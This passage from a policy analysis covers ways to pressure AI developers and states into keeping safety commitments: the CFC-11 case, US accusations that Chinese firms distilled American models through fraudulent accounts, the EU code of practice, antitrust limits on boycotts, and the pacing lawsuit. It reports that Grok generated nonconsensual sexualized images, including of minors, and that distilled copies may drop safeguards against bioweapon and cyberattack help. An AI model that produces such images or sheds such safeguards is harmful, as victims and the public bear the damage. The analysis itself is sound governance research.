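Foreign criticism made a large difference to public approval only when the government had kept part of its promise. Most people already disapproved if it did nothing, and most were satisfied if it kept its promise in full. They were unsure about the 5% cut, so foreign opinion could sway them. Without criticism, a government that made the full cut instead of the 5% cut gained only nine points of approval. If foreigners criticized it only when it fell short, it gained about thirty.

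A government could also limit the damage by how it responded. If it admitted that the critics were right and promised to do more, approval of the 5% cut fell by only 8 points instead of 22. If it told foreigners not to meddle, approval fell by 16 points. Defiance helped among Republicans and independents but backfired among Democrats.

Tingley and Tomz found that criticism from American allies was no more effective than criticism from other countries, which seems to contradict Terman. However, they compared allies with "countries that were not US allies", a description that covers many neutral states. They did not test criticism from a declared rival such as China, which Terman would expect to cause the most resentment.

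The experiments measured what voters thought of a policy rather than what a government did. They also ensured that everyone in the critical groups read the criticism, which many voters would never hear of in real life. A survey of people closer to government covered more than 800 experts and diplomats who had registered for UN climate conferences. According to UC San Diego, 77% agreed with using countries' progress reports to name and shame, and 57% expected it to have a substantial effect. But the respondents have spent years on climate agreements and may be too hopeful about them.

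For AI, the American experiments suggest concentrating on democratic governments that have only partly kept a promise. If a government signs a declaration in favour of independent testing and then gives its safety institute no staff, voters may well be undecided until someone points this out. The experiments provide much less evidence about states outside an agreement, since the United States in the scenario had joined the agreement and made a promise. When other researchers asked people whether their country should join an imaginary treaty against explosive weapons, praise from abroad raised support but shaming did not. For real human rights treaties, moderate shaming was associated with more ratification and heavy shaming with less, possibly because an isolated government stops trying to fit in.

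Tingley and Tomz also mention the argument that publicizing violations can weaken a norm by making the violations look normal. AI scorecards carry this risk. A minister who learns that no developer got more than a C+ might conclude that the guidelines are unrealistic. The accuser can reduce the risk by reporting how many others follow the guideline in dispute.

### The banned gas from eastern China

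The clearest success in publicly exposing a breach by a state's industry involved CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas once common in insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol, a treaty, required developing countries to stop producing it by 2010. China had reported that it had stopped, and had accepted money from the protocol's fund to help its factories switch to other chemicals.

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the previous decade. Scientists had expected leaks of the gas from old buildings and refrigerators to shrink slowly, but the team calculated that global emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which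 placed the source in the north, and air samples from Hawaii pointed to eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making the gas again, but did not name a country.

That summer, reporters from The New York Times and investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, approached Chinese foam makers and chemical traders. Eighteen companies in ten provinces told the group that they used CFC-11, mainly because it was cheaper than the legal substitutes and made good foam.

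A year later, in May 2019, Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues concluded that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more of the gas in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They used monitoring stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, where concentrations jump when the wind blows from a polluted region, and combined the readings with wind models to estimate where the gas had come from. The extra emissions from eastern China explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the rest of the world well enough to locate the remainder.

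The Chinese government began to act before Rigby's paper appeared. It inspected more than a thousand companies in 2018, closed illegal production sites, and later prosecuted a foam company. Inspectors found much less CFC-11 than the atmospheric estimates implied, so they either missed most of the producers or frightened them into stopping.

In 2021 Montzka's team reported that global CFC-11 emissions had fallen by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26%, between 2018 and 2019, roughly back to their 2008–2012 level. Sunyoung Park of Kyungpook National University and colleagues found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to about their earlier level, accounting for around 60% of the global fall. Publicity and the inspections that followed are the most likely cause, because emissions had been high for about five years and fell soon after they were exposed. However, there was no comparison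 group, and other Chinese campaigns against polluting factories may have contributed.

### Would the same thing work for AI?

In the CFC-11 case, it helped that China had already accepted the Montreal Protocol, that the gas left a physical trace, and that stopping was cheap. These conditions are mostly absent for AI, although some narrow demands come closer to meeting them.

Every member of the United Nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol, so China could dispute the measurements but hardly the rule. Ratification alone cannot explain the success, since Hafner-Burton found that ratifying human rights treaties did not make governments more responsive. The ozone treaty's definite limit for CFC-11, which was close to zero, may have mattered more. The treaty was also backed by money and possible trade restrictions. The Paris AI declaration sets no comparable limit, and China has not joined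 it. An accuser could more easily cite a rule that China has adopted itself, such as one of its binding domestic rules on AI.

The physical trace let scientists in several countries check the accusation without Beijing's permission. They could also use the same stations to see whether emissions fell. Skipped safety tests leave no comparable trace, so outsiders may have no independent way to confirm an AI developer's claim that it has reformed.

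The remedy was easy because foam makers could use other chemicals and the government lost nothing important by closing illegal plants. It could also blame small companies rather than admit that it had broken the treaty itself. Publishing a missing AI test report would be similarly easy, and a government could order a developer to do it without much embarrassment. Delaying a frontier model would be harder when leaders see AI as central to their economy and armed forces, because they would want to protect the companies they value most.

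### The distillation accusations

In 2026, American companies and officials accused Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, without permission and often using false accounts. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000, less than 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, perhaps the best known of the three.

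Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence. It had traced accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, matched information in Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff, and compared MiniMax's activity with the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. These claims were specific enough for the accused companies to answer, but TechInformed reported that none had done so at the time. Anthropic did not publish the account records, so outsiders had to trust its reading of them. It did say that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms.

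The US government added its own accusation on 23 April, in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported on the memo and noted that OpenAI had made similar complaints earlier in the year. According to PC Gamer, which cited the Financial Times, the memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander". In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts.

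The most detailed official accusation followed on 8 September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of this. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that the advisory even matched particular models, linking Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, to data from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Shepard's *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (2026) points out that the agencies published the advisory a few weeks before President Xi Jinping was due in Washington.

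### The Chinese view

China's commerce ministry replied the next day, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral technique by which models learn from one another, used by companies around the world. It said that China offers its own open models to everyone, including Americans, and that some American companies have said they distilled Chinese models. The ministry therefore accused Washington of a double standard for presenting a normal practice as an attack when Chinese companies used it. It believed the real aim was to keep an American monopoly on computing power and data, and to stop other countries from sharing in the benefits of AI. It offered professional discussions on equal terms but promised countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

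Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports but credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Writing in the same state newspaper, Chen and Li (2026) complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the advisory contained no evidence. Liu Wei, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, told them that Washington habitually confused commercial competition with national security to justify more sanctions. They also cited nearly 200 American startups that had asked their government not to cut off Chinese open models. On safety, they pointed to a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its latest model before release.

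Some of this is persuasive, because distillation is not illegal in itself and some American companies have done what they complain about. According to Engadget, OpenAI has noted that Elon Musk admitted in court that xAI used OpenAI's output to train its models. Yet the American agencies list xAI's Grok among the victims. Chinese readers could fairly ask why nobody issued a security advisory about xAI.

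The ministry defended distillation in general, but the Americans objected mainly to how the companies got access. If the companies did use thousands of false accounts to get around a ban, that was not a neutral technique. Distilling an open model whose licence permits it is also different from distilling a commercial service whose terms forbid it. The missing evidence is a stronger objection to the government's advisory than to Anthropic's post, which at least explained how the company had made each identification. An independent examiner could settle much of the dispute by checking a sample of the account records in confidence.

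### A safety complaint or a commercial one?

Anthropic did give a safety reason for its accusation, arguing that models built by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that the danger spreads if a developer then releases the model openly. This is plausible, since a company that copies Claude's coding skills has no need to copy its refusals. But Anthropic's post included no tests of the resulting models. The argument would have been much stronger with evidence that they gave more dangerous help than similar models trained without distillation.

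The post also argued for restrictions on selling chips to China, which Anthropic had long supported, and warned that distillation lets Chinese companies close the competitive gap that the restrictions are meant to preserve. The American agencies' summary also presented distillation as a threat to "U.S. technological leadership". A company may believe that an American lead makes the world safer, but it also profits from that lead. This gives Chinese officials an easy reason to dismiss the safety argument, and may make them more suspicious of the next American complaint, even if that complaint is only about safety.

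The main charges are that the companies broke terms of use and evaded regional bans, neither of which breaches a safety guideline. A voluntary safety body can leave terms of use to the companies that set them and to the courts. Z.ai's failure to publish by 2025 the safety framework it promised in Seoul would be a smaller complaint, but a more suitable one for such a body to make.

### What changed afterwards

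There is little sign so far that the accusations have changed Chinese conduct. At talks in Chengdu in July, American officials told Chinese regulators that some distillation might amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended the technique and said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments. These details come from a November 2026 Reuters investigation, which NDTV carried as *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*.

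Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use and that Beijing encouraged it as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. But the official documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models. The research papers Reuters describes date from November 2024 to February 2026, before most of the accusations, so they cannot show whether anyone stopped or continued afterwards. The best evidence would be the American companies' records of suspicious traffic before and after each accusation, although a fall could mean that the copying had become harder to detect.

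Beijing responded as Terman's work would predict when a rival attacks a source of national pride. Mao answered a question about copying by praising Chinese self-reliance. But the theory is hard to test on one case, because a government that believed its companies had done nothing wrong would also have rejected the charge. The companies also have a strong commercial reason to continue distillation, though how much it helps them is in dispute. Despite the quarrel, the two governments still discussed an emergency channel for AI incidents later in September.

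The accusations may have been more useful as warnings to other American developers. The September advisory recommended that they share information about suspicious accounts and alter their models' responses to suspected copying. Such steps could make distillation harder even if attitudes in China did not change.

The Chinese side has shown one modest sign of movement. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that Chinese developers had recently asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organized collection of its output begins. They were worried about the political sensitivity of distillation, so foreign criticism probably contributed to the request. If the regulator answers publicly, critics can judge Chinese companies by a Chinese rule, which Beijing would find harder to dismiss than an American company's terms of use.

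## Joint pressure on companies, and the competition law that limits it

Chinese developers who were worried about distillation took their questions to their own regulator, presumably because it could cause them serious problems. Every developer depends on suppliers, funders and those who control access to markets, such as regulators. If one of them withdraws, the developer can lose far more than it would from a bad headline. How much it loses depends on how soon the withdrawal affects it and what alternatives it has.

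### What a developer depends on

| Dependency | How quickly a refusal hurts | Substitutes | Who can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Months or years, because chips already delivered keep working | Rented computing, other chip designs, smuggling | Each chipmaker; governments through export law |
| Cloud computing | Hours or days for a service that runs on it | Another provider, or the developer's own data centres | Each provider, within its contracts |
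| App stores | Days for new users; installed apps keep working for a while | The developer's website | Apple and Google, separately; some regulators and courts |
| Investors | At the next funding round | A rich parent company, sovereign wealth funds, debt | Each investor |
| Insurers | At renewal, usually once a year | Paying for losses itself | Each insurer |
| Government contracts | Weeks or months | Private customers, other governments | The government that buys |
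| Large markets | Days for a block, years for a disputed fine | Other countries; users may get around a block | National governments, regulators and courts |

Within three days in January 2021, Google and Apple removed the social network Parler from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Rioters had used Parler before the attack on the US Capitol. The company had no data centres of its own, and the network was offline for about a month. An AI developer that rents its servers could be forced offline in the same way, but xAI, Google and Meta own much of their computing, so this kind of refusal would have little effect on them.

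A lawsuit that xAI filed in August 2025 gives some idea of how much the app stores matter. xAI claimed that Apple favoured ChatGPT and ranked Grok too low, and it sought billions of dollars, according to JD Journal's *Apple and OpenAI Push to Dismiss Elon Musk’s Antitrust Lawsuit* (2025). Apple replied that a platform need not treat all apps alike, particularly on matters such as safety. Removal from an app store would presumably hurt a developer more than a low ranking.

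Chips are harder to replace, but a developer that can't buy more of them can keep running its current models while its next ones fall behind. Nvidia could on its own refuse to supply a customer, but it would lose the sale and, because it dominates the market, might also face a monopoly case.

Investors probably have the most influence just before a company sells shares to the public. In November 2026, protesters gathered outside Anthropic's Manhattan offices to oppose its planned share sale, which could value the company at about $1.4 trillion, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. They feared a financial crash more than unsafe models, but safety campaigners could also protest before a share sale. Insurers can ask detailed questions and charge more for bad answers, but so far some have preferred to avoid the subject. In January 2026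 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Such an exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies, so it gives neither a reason to behave better.

Governments can also use their contracts to pressure companies to be less cautious. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on using them for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

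Invented numbers can illustrate the leverage condition. A developer would gain $600 million by skipping outside tests and releasing a model three months early, and it puts the chance of exposure at 50%. Losing the app stores for a year would cost it $500 million, losing its government contracts $300 million, and losing the European market $1.25 billion. The first two losses together would not deter it, because its expected loss would be 0.5 × $800 million, or $400 million. Losing the European market alone would narrowly deter it, because 0.5 × $1.25 billion is $625 million, but only if the developer is sure that Europe will act. All three losses together would cost $1.925 billion, because the European loss already includes $125 million of the app-store loss. If the developer sees only a 60% chance that all three would follow exposure, and otherwise expects no loss, its expected loss is 0.5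 × 0.6 × $1.925 billion, or about $578 million, so it skips the tests.

### Grok's sexualized images

In December 2025, users discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok would digitally undress people in uploaded photographs. It was soon producing thousands of nonconsensual sexualized images an hour, including images of minors, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

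Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia blocked it a day later. On 12 January Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The European Commission ordered X, the social network on which Grok runs, to preserve its internal documents about the chatbot. India demanded compliance reports, Brazil's chief prosecutor threatened legal action unless X stopped the images within five days, and California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter. French investigators, who already had a case open, raided X's Paris offices in early February.

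xAI gave way in stages. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which the British prime minister's office said merely turned unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people on the platform to put them in revealing clothes. It also said it would block the creation of such images in places where they are illegal. Malaysia and Indonesia had both restored access by early February.

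xAI changed the product itself within a week of the first national block, whereas the companies in earlier disputes mostly just published documents. Just Security nevertheless calls the global response a failure. xAI did the minimum each country required, so users elsewhere could continue, and a ban in Indonesia could not compel anything outside Indonesia. The article considers this an easy case, because no country protects images of child sexual abuse as free expression. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after the changes still got sexualized images from most of their prompts, even when they said the subject had not consented.

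Some of the parties with the most leverage did not use it. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, but neither did. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round on 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, and six days later the Pentagon said it would put Grok on its networks. It therefore seems fair to call the coordination a failure, but too harsh to say the same of what individual governments achieved.

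The article proposes that national AI safety institutes exchange data on cross-border incidents within 24 to 48 hours, and that governments commit to a minimum response when one of them raises an alarm. The commitment to respond would probably have helped more in this case, since everyone knew about the images within days. Fifty-seven members of the European Parliament also called for a ban on "nudification" tools. The EU has since adopted a ban on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material that applies from 2 December 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

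### The European code and the companies that refused it

The Grok images broke existing laws in many countries. For most other risks from frontier models, the nearest equivalent to such laws is the EU's AI Act. In July 2025, the EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the Act. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last concerns only the most advanced models.

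Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions overreach.

The Act still applies to both companies despite their refusals. Both must document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, they must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Signing the code changes how a company shows that it complies. The Commission mainly checks whether a signatory follows the code, while a company that hasn't signed must devise its own method and persuade the Commission that it is adequate. The Commission has warned that non-signatories may receive more requests for information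 and for access to their models. It may also consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $200 billion, roughly Meta's size, the maximum would be $6 billion. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

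Four months of enforcement is too short to tell whether developers that refuse the code are treated more harshly, because such cases are slow. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million under another law, the Digital Services Act, two years after opening its investigation. A developer can also stay out of Europe, as Meta partly did in 2024 when it withheld some Llama models from the EU because of the regulatory environment.

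Companies sign the code largely because doing so makes a legal duty easier to meet. A private body could offer a similar benefit only if regulators, insurers or large buyers accepted membership as evidence of good practice.

### When rivals refuse together

A government may shut a company out of its market, but rival companies that agree to do so risk breaking the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition law. Its first section prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so defendants cannot excuse them by pointing to good effects. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the choice between these two approaches would decide a case about slowing AI development.

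An agreement among competitors not to deal with another firm is a group boycott. The precedent that most resembles an AI blacklist is the 1930s boycott by the Fashion Originators' Guild, a group of American dress designers and manufacturers that wanted to stop other makers from selling cheap copies of its members' designs. The members agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies. The guild sent inspectors into shops, held hearings, fined members who broke the rules, and kept a card index with red cards for uncooperative retailers. More than 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, many under threat.

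The Supreme Court ruled against the guild in 1941, holding that it could not defend the boycott by arguing that copying was wrong, or even illegal. Punishing illegal copying was a job for the courts, not for a private group with its own rules and tribunal. A voluntary AI body with inspectors, a review panel and a public list would look rather similar to the guild if its members agreed not to deal with anyone on the list. A joint refusal to serve companies suspected of distillation would be even closer to the guild's case, since it would also punish copying.

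Courts have since been more lenient with groups that serve a useful purpose. Northwest Wholesale Stationers, a purchasing cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops, expelled one member without a hearing. In 1985 the Supreme Court held that this was not automatically illegal. The expelled shop would first have to show that the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed in order to compete. Expelling a company from the Frontier Model Forum would probably get the same lenient treatment at first. The legal risk would be much greater if developers needed membership to buy chips or cloud computing. A body that includes most frontier developers may also well have market power.

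Good motives are no defense for a boycott that is illegal per se. In 1983 about 100 lawyers who defended poor people in Washington, D.C., refused new cases until the city raised their fees, which it soon did. They argued that better pay would mean better legal representation. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court held that they had illegally fixed prices and that freedom of speech did not protect the boycott. They could campaign together for higher fees, but they could not jointly refuse work to get them. The Court distinguished an earlier civil rights boycott because its participants wanted equality, not higher incomes. AI users with no financial stake would therefore be in a stronger legal position than rival developers if they organized a boycott.

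Safety arguments have also failed. An engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that low bids would lead to dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Developers who agreed with each other to slow down would risk the same ruling. Holland & Knight think a court would look much more favourably on companies that jointly fund safety research but decide separately when to develop and release their models.

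### What rivals can still do

Companies are usually free to choose their customers. A cloud provider that drops a developer after reading an accusation against it is fairly safe under the Sherman Act if it decides alone and isn't protecting a monopoly. Several companies may drop the same developer at about the same time if each decides independently. After Amazon stopped hosting Parler, Parler accused it of conspiring with Twitter, but a federal judge found very little evidence of an agreement and refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

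Publishing a critical opinion is also safer than organizing a boycott. In 1989 a federal appeals court rejected a claim that an association of eye doctors had broken competition law by calling a type of surgery experimental. The association had published its view but had not stopped its members from performing the operation or punished those who did.

Under competition law, competitors may petition the government together, even if they hope to gain from the result. They can ask Congress to require outside testing, or ask an agency to investigate a rival that skips it. This protection covers genuine attempts to persuade the government, not private penalties the companies impose while they wait for it to act.

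In the invented Corvane case, the secretariat could therefore publish its notice and send it to cloud providers. The four competitors that fund the secretariat could each decide separately whether to keep selling Corvane access to their models. If they met and agreed to cut Corvane off, they would be running a boycott. The secretariat should tell them in writing to decide separately and not collect reports on what each decided.

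Some sharing of safety information is probably lawful too. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests treating information about model weaknesses and malicious use similarly, but warns that discussions of release dates, capabilities or spending on training are riskier.

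### The lawsuit over pacing

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They claim that the companies broke the Sherman Act by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They say the agreement would make subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they seek an injunction and triple damages, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

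The complaint relies on press reports and executives' public statements, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Dario Amodei's September essay on pacing (deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up) as an offer, and the other executives' statements of support as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption from competition law. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs argue that the companies understood the legal risk and went ahead anyway.

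The plaintiffs object to companies that "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes them. They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reports that they accept that each company may slow down by itself, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for regulation or an exemption. The Supreme Court drew nearly the same line between campaigning and joint action in the trial lawyers' case.

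The plaintiffs may have difficulty proving an agreement. Altman said he agreed with Amodei about pacing and promised to admit embedded evaluators, but a company can admit evaluators without coordinating with anyone. An agreed limit on computing or an agreed release date would be much stronger evidence. Lehane's statement may matter more than the posts of support, depending on what the companies discussed in those weeks. The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement by senior staff at several labs, but they were asking governments to act, which companies may lawfully do together.

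The case was still at an early stage in November. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself from the other defendants and move its part of the dispute to private arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). On 16 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself. This procedural decision doesn't settle whether the companies had an agreement or whether it was illegal.

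### The request for a waiver

Amodei had foreseen the legal problem in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the labs, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In October, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together.

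The response was cool. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted to keep competitors out. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work but offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Biden-era officials Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter also saw no need for an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

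The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports the views of a group of competition experts, whom its summary doesn't name. Most opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several mentioned the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harm competition.

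Guidance would bind only the agency that issues it. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, could still sue, although a court might find the agency's view persuasive. Only Congress could provide full protection. An existing law on joint research offers partial protection. Under it, courts judge registered projects under the rule of reason and limit plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of triple damages. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That seems right for testing methods and incident reports, but a joint slowdown is much harder to fit into existing law.

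The White House Accord doesn't provide the waiver, and a president cannot suspend the Sherman Act by signing a voluntary document. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists no waiver among the milestones of 3 December. Most of the Accord's steps don't require one, because each company can hire its own auditor and set up its own board committee. The companies would run more risk if they agreed among themselves on limits to training, even with officials present. When oil companies jointly bought surplus gasoline in the 1930s to support its price, they pointed out that federal officials had known about it. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that tacit approval from officials gave them no immunity.

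### Does safety pressure protect incumbents?

Ferguson's remark about moats sums up a wider complaint. The American Conservative argues that testing and auditing cost a large company little compared with its revenue, but could put a small one out of business. A joint slowdown would also let companies that lose money cut their spending without fear that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them. The article compares the proposed inspections with railway cartels, which lobbied for published rates so that no member could secretly undercut the others. It also argues that rules against open models could weaken defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it could not use Claude because of the model's safeguards, so it turned to GLM, an open Chinese model.

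The White House Accord has attracted a similar charge. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* notes the Accord's suggestion that these measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations". The signatories would then have written the rules to fit controls they already had, while smaller competitors would have to build those controls from nothing. This overstates how ready the signatories were. At least some of them probably still had work to do, since they were still setting deadlines for these controls in December.

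Companies have abused safety standards before. In 1980 American makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of a widely used fire code. They recruited 230 people to join the private association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where a proposal to allow plastic pipes failed by 394 votes to 390. A manufacturer of plastic pipes sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the code as law.

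Yet a rule can benefit incumbents and still be necessary. Drug trials favour large companies, but few patients would want to abolish them. Pacing may also hurt the leaders most, because a limit on the most advanced models gives followers time to catch up. This argument fails if the rules also slow the followers, or if the leaders use the pause to agree on prices or divide up customers.

Some demands for restraint come from outside the incumbent companies. Four nonprofit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI in a California court on 12 November 2026, according to Tom's Guide. The nonprofits, which don't compete with the companies for customers, want a judge to stop them from developing or releasing new models. Three of the defendants in the September suit, which alleges an agreement to slow down, had publicly backed pacing on the day Amodei proposed it. Those three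 are now also being sued for failing to stop.

A body can design its rules to reduce the advantage to incumbents. It could apply expensive tests only to models above a capability threshold, pay for small developers' audits from a common fund, and let outsiders vote on the standards. It could also stop evaluators from telling one developer about another's release plans, which would make secret coordination harder. Thresholds won't satisfy everyone. The American Conservative points out that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from his plan for industrial cartels during the Great Depression. A more informative test of a rule is whether it forces its authors to do something expensive that they weren't already doing.

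## Joint pressure on states

Competition law stops companies from agreeing to shut out a rival, but governments can openly agree to shut out a country, and some treaties require it. *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes two common ways treaties deal with countries that have not joined. Some require members to encourage these countries to join, while others restrict members' trade with them unless they meet the treaty's requirements. These trade restrictions, called non-party measures, are the model for several proposals to enforce AI safety rules.

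### The ozone treaty's trade restrictions

The Montreal Protocol, under which China gave up CFC-11, faced a free-rider problem. A country that stayed out could keep making cheap CFCs, sell them to countries whose producers had closed, and still benefit from a recovering ozone layer. The negotiators wrote Article 4 to take away that advantage.

The restrictions in *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), came in stages. From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports from outsiders of five CFCs and three halons (chemicals used in fire extinguishers), the first group of controlled substances. Three years later, they also had to stop exporting these substances to outsiders. They had to list products that contain the substances, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those products from outsiders. Finally, they agreed to discourage exports to outsiders of the technology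 for making the chemicals, and to give no new subsidies or credit for such exports. Equipment for recycling the chemicals or developing substitutes was exempt, so an outsider could still get help to comply.

A state outside the treaty could escape the trade bans without joining if it supplied data on its chemicals and a meeting of the members found that it fully complied with the limits. The bans therefore give outsiders a reason to comply even if they dislike the treaty. A member that has not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical only.

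Another Montreal Protocol rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customer countries to join. The treaty limits each member's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If a member made 100 tonnes of a chemical and exported 20 to a non-member, its official consumption would be 100 tonnes instead of 80, and it might have to cut its own use to stay under its limit. If the customer joined, the figure would return to 80.

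The treaty began with 46 countries, including all the major producers, and reached universal membership in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. South Korea, a big exporter of cars and electronics, joined on 27 February 1992 (LegaCarta, *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*), ten months before the export ban began. The timing suggests that trade mattered, but countries also had other reasons to join. Members had set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries with their costs, and developing countries that joined got ten extra years to phase out the chemicals. American industries had argued that no affordable alternatives existed, but many stopped using CFCs faster or more cheaply than predicted. The trade measures probably helped, but nobody knows how well they would have worked if compliance had been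 expensive.

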